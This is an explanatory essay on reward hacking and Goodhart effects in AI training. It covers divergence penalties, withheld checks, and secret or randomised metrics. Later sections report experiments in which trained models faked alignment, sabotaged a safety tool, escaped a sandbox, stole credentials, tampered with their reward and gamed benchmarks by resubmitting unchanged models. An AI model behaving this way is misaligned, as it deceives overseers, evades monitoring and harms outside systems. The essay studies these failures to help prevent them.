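Picking at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of possible changes makes no change more than 1/*q* times as likely as it would be if picked at random from all of them. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of a change picked at random from all of them, even if every harmful change scores very highly. A limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because an optimiser can stay within the limit while making a few very rare changes millions of times more likely.

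The guarantee applies to each choice separately, so the overall risk grows with the number of choices. If the company makes 600 such choices from the top 1 per cent, it will almost certainly pick at least one disaster. The chance is 45 per cent if it picks from the top 10 per cent, and 6 per cent if it picks at random. The candidates also have to be fairly safe to begin with. If they come from the agent's own search for high scores, harmful changes may already be common among them.

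The company can also stop rewarding a metric once it reaches a set level, as in the page speed example. But Manheim warns that a limit can become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

### A stronger penalty for unlikely behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in ordinary behaviour. In their traffic simulation, high average speed usually means short journeys. But when they trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic moved freely, while the cars queuing on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so observing ordinary traffic would not have shown that the proxy would fail.

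They measure how far behaviour has moved from the ordinary with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence,

χ²(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*)² / *Q*(*x*) − 1,

where *Q* is the original behaviour and *P* the optimised one. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of *r* under the original behaviour, they prove that

gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations. For example, suppose that *r* is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2.25, the goal has risen by at least 0.125. If χ² is 4, the formula allows it to have fallen by up to 0.25. Subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy therefore helps to keep training in the region where the goal cannot have got worse.

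This penalty also guards against the trick that heavy tails allow under a KL penalty. In the earlier example, making the high-scoring answers rarer and more extreme cuts the KL divergence almost to zero but raises the χ² divergence from about 3,200 to 100,000. χ² grows in proportion to the factor by which an answer has become likelier, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that factor.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare a system with the original by the situations it gets into as well as by its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a program that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the original in its actions, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

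The table shows the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs, at the penalty strength that worked best.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 | 9.2 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.2 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.3 | 16.94 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.7 | – |
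| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.2 | – |
| No training on the proxy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.3 | 16.37 |

Any penalty was far better than none. In the glucose simulation, nearly all of the further improvement came from comparing situations, and switching from KL to χ² added little. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread between the KL runs. The best result in the pandemic simulation, −10.2, came from a KL penalty on situations alone. The proof therefore supports χ² more strongly than these results do. The researchers also chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not do, although χ² worked over a wider range of strengths.

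### What training does to a check

In these experiments, a larger reward model provided the chatbot's true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a comparison with a chatbot trained directly on the larger model, because they found that a chatbot could exploit that model too with enough optimisation. The larger model was useful as a check partly because nothing had been optimised against it.

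Suppose the booking company has two measures, A and B, of its 1,000 page designs. Each equals the true value plus a standard normal error. The company can select on A and keep B as a check, or select on the average of both.

| Selection | Correlation of errors | Winner's true value | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 0 | 2.29 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| On A | 0.8 | 2.29 | 4.58 | 4.12 |
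| On the average | 0 | 2.65 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

Selecting on the average of A and B finds a better design, but both measures then overestimate its value by 1.32, and their agreement makes the estimate look trustworthy. If the company withholds B from the selection and the errors are independent, it gets a slightly worse design but an accurate estimate of its value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, B appears to confirm A's overestimate, so the company accepts a slightly worse design for little gain in accuracy.

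Whether to withhold a measure therefore depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the training measure, which is usually unknown. The company can estimate this by asking engineers to review some of the designs that A rates highest. If B's ratings are close to the engineers' and A's are much higher, B is worth withholding. The review has to include designs that the agent has already optimised, because errors that are uncorrelated in ordinary designs may be correlated in optimised ones.

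A model trained against a monitor may also learn to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Even a check that is never used in training becomes less reliable if the company reruns the agent until the check gives a good result, for the same reason that a reused holdout set does.

### Secret, random and late measures

Manheim discusses several ways to keep people from gaming a metric. The most direct is to keep it secret. People still need to understand the goal, or the rewards will seem arbitrary and will not motivate them. They also gradually work out the metric by seeing what earns a reward, and managers may leak it if their own results depend on it. Secret metrics therefore work best when an organisation uses them once and then changes them, as schools do with exam questions. The main drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether the metric is fair or whether its owners have manipulated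 it.

Keeping a test secret can cause problems, even though a coding agent won't resent it. The company's customers and regulators may want to know how it decides that a change is safe, and its engineers can't learn from an unexplained rejection. The test may also be hard to keep secret from a language model. OpenAI says that, without special prompting, several leading models at intermediate stages of training reason explicitly about what their grader will reward.

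Manheim also proposes randomising the weights on several metrics, which makes gaming any one of them less rewarding. Random weights may seem unfair, and they match the goal less well than deliberate ones. They also deter a program less than a person. Suppose a company uses five metrics, and a trick raises one of them by 10 points. If the company averages all five, the trick adds 2 points to the score. If it draws one metric at random, the trick adds 10 points a fifth of the time, which is still 2 on average. A cautious employee might not bother, but a program that maximises its average score has as much reason to use the trick as before. Rubric Dropout, which removes criteria at random during training, had a similarly limited benefit.

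An organisation that chooses its metric after the work is done can announce beforehand that it will discard any measure that someone appears to have gamed, which gives people a reason not to try. Choosing late delays feedback and gives discretion to whoever makes the choice, so Manheim recommends leaving it to someone with no direct involvement. The booking company could let the agent work on its usual score overnight, then judge the 40 surviving changes in the morning on a measure the agent never saw. If the company lists several such measures beforehand and draws one by lot, nobody can pick the one that favours a change they like.

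### When reward hacking gets through training

These precautions probably won't prevent all reward hacking, and it may affect a model's behaviour beyond the tasks where it earns reward. The AI company Anthropic has tested this by deliberately letting models learn to cheat.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to pretend to be aligned and to cooperate with imagined criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in chat but not in programming.

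Strict warnings against cheating in the training instructions led to more misalignment elsewhere, while telling the model that cheating was allowed led to much less. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses this kind of permission, called *inoculation prompting*, as a backstop when it trains its Claude models. It limits the side effects of cheating but does not stop the cheating itself. In a separate study, Anthropic found that it can be hard to predict which prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

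The August 2026 experiment was closer to ordinary training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

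Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no visible grader or when it had nothing to gain by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or, unlike the 2025 model, to sabotage research. They say that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal that anything was wrong. Anthropic's audits of its released models likewise gave no warning, before release, of the misalignment behind its 2026 security incidents. The company has since added tests that target this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

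Both experiments were artificial, because one gave the model hints and the other used environments chosen for their faults. Qi and colleagues regard theirs as a plausible picture of what training would produce if Anthropic had not worked to prevent reward hacking. Their experiment shows what unchecked cheating can lead to, but not how often this happens when developers try to prevent it. Results from other settings are mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a partial version of the 2025 result. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned.

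### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) optimised some safety measures hard while withholding others. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten faults, including flattery, deception and obedience to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared the results.

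For each fault, the agents optimised between three and five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5. One that closes 90, 60 and 0 per cent has the same ordinary average but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting a benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

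The researchers withheld two measures from the agents. One was another benchmark for the same fault, and the agents' instructions never mentioned this benchmark. The other was Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with a model and tries to provoke misbehaviour. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten faults. That benchmark also helped decide which of the leading methods went on to the Petri audit, so Petri was the more independent test. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on Petri for almost every fault and length of conversation. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

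When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports using several metrics, and suggests that the benchmarks differed enough in their errors for a combination to help. But the withheld measures tested for the same ten faults, so they might share blind spots with the benchmarks. Petri is also a behavioural audit, and a misaligned model can do well on ordinary tests of behaviour, as Hacker-Opus shows.

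A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that noise would raise its score. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, through a lucky resubmission. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluations.

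Chance also affects the comparison with people. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on. But each winning method had the best of about 150 noisy scores, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This time the agent optimised the Petri score itself. With only about 2,400 training examples, the score reached 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. The researchers rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often. The result is still weaker evidence than the first experiment's, because Petri was no longer an independent measure.

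Both experiments also depended on someone already knowing which faults to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks in safety research are hard to supervise, and that agents could produce work on them that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. If a fault is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for the agents to optimise or for researchers to withhold from them.
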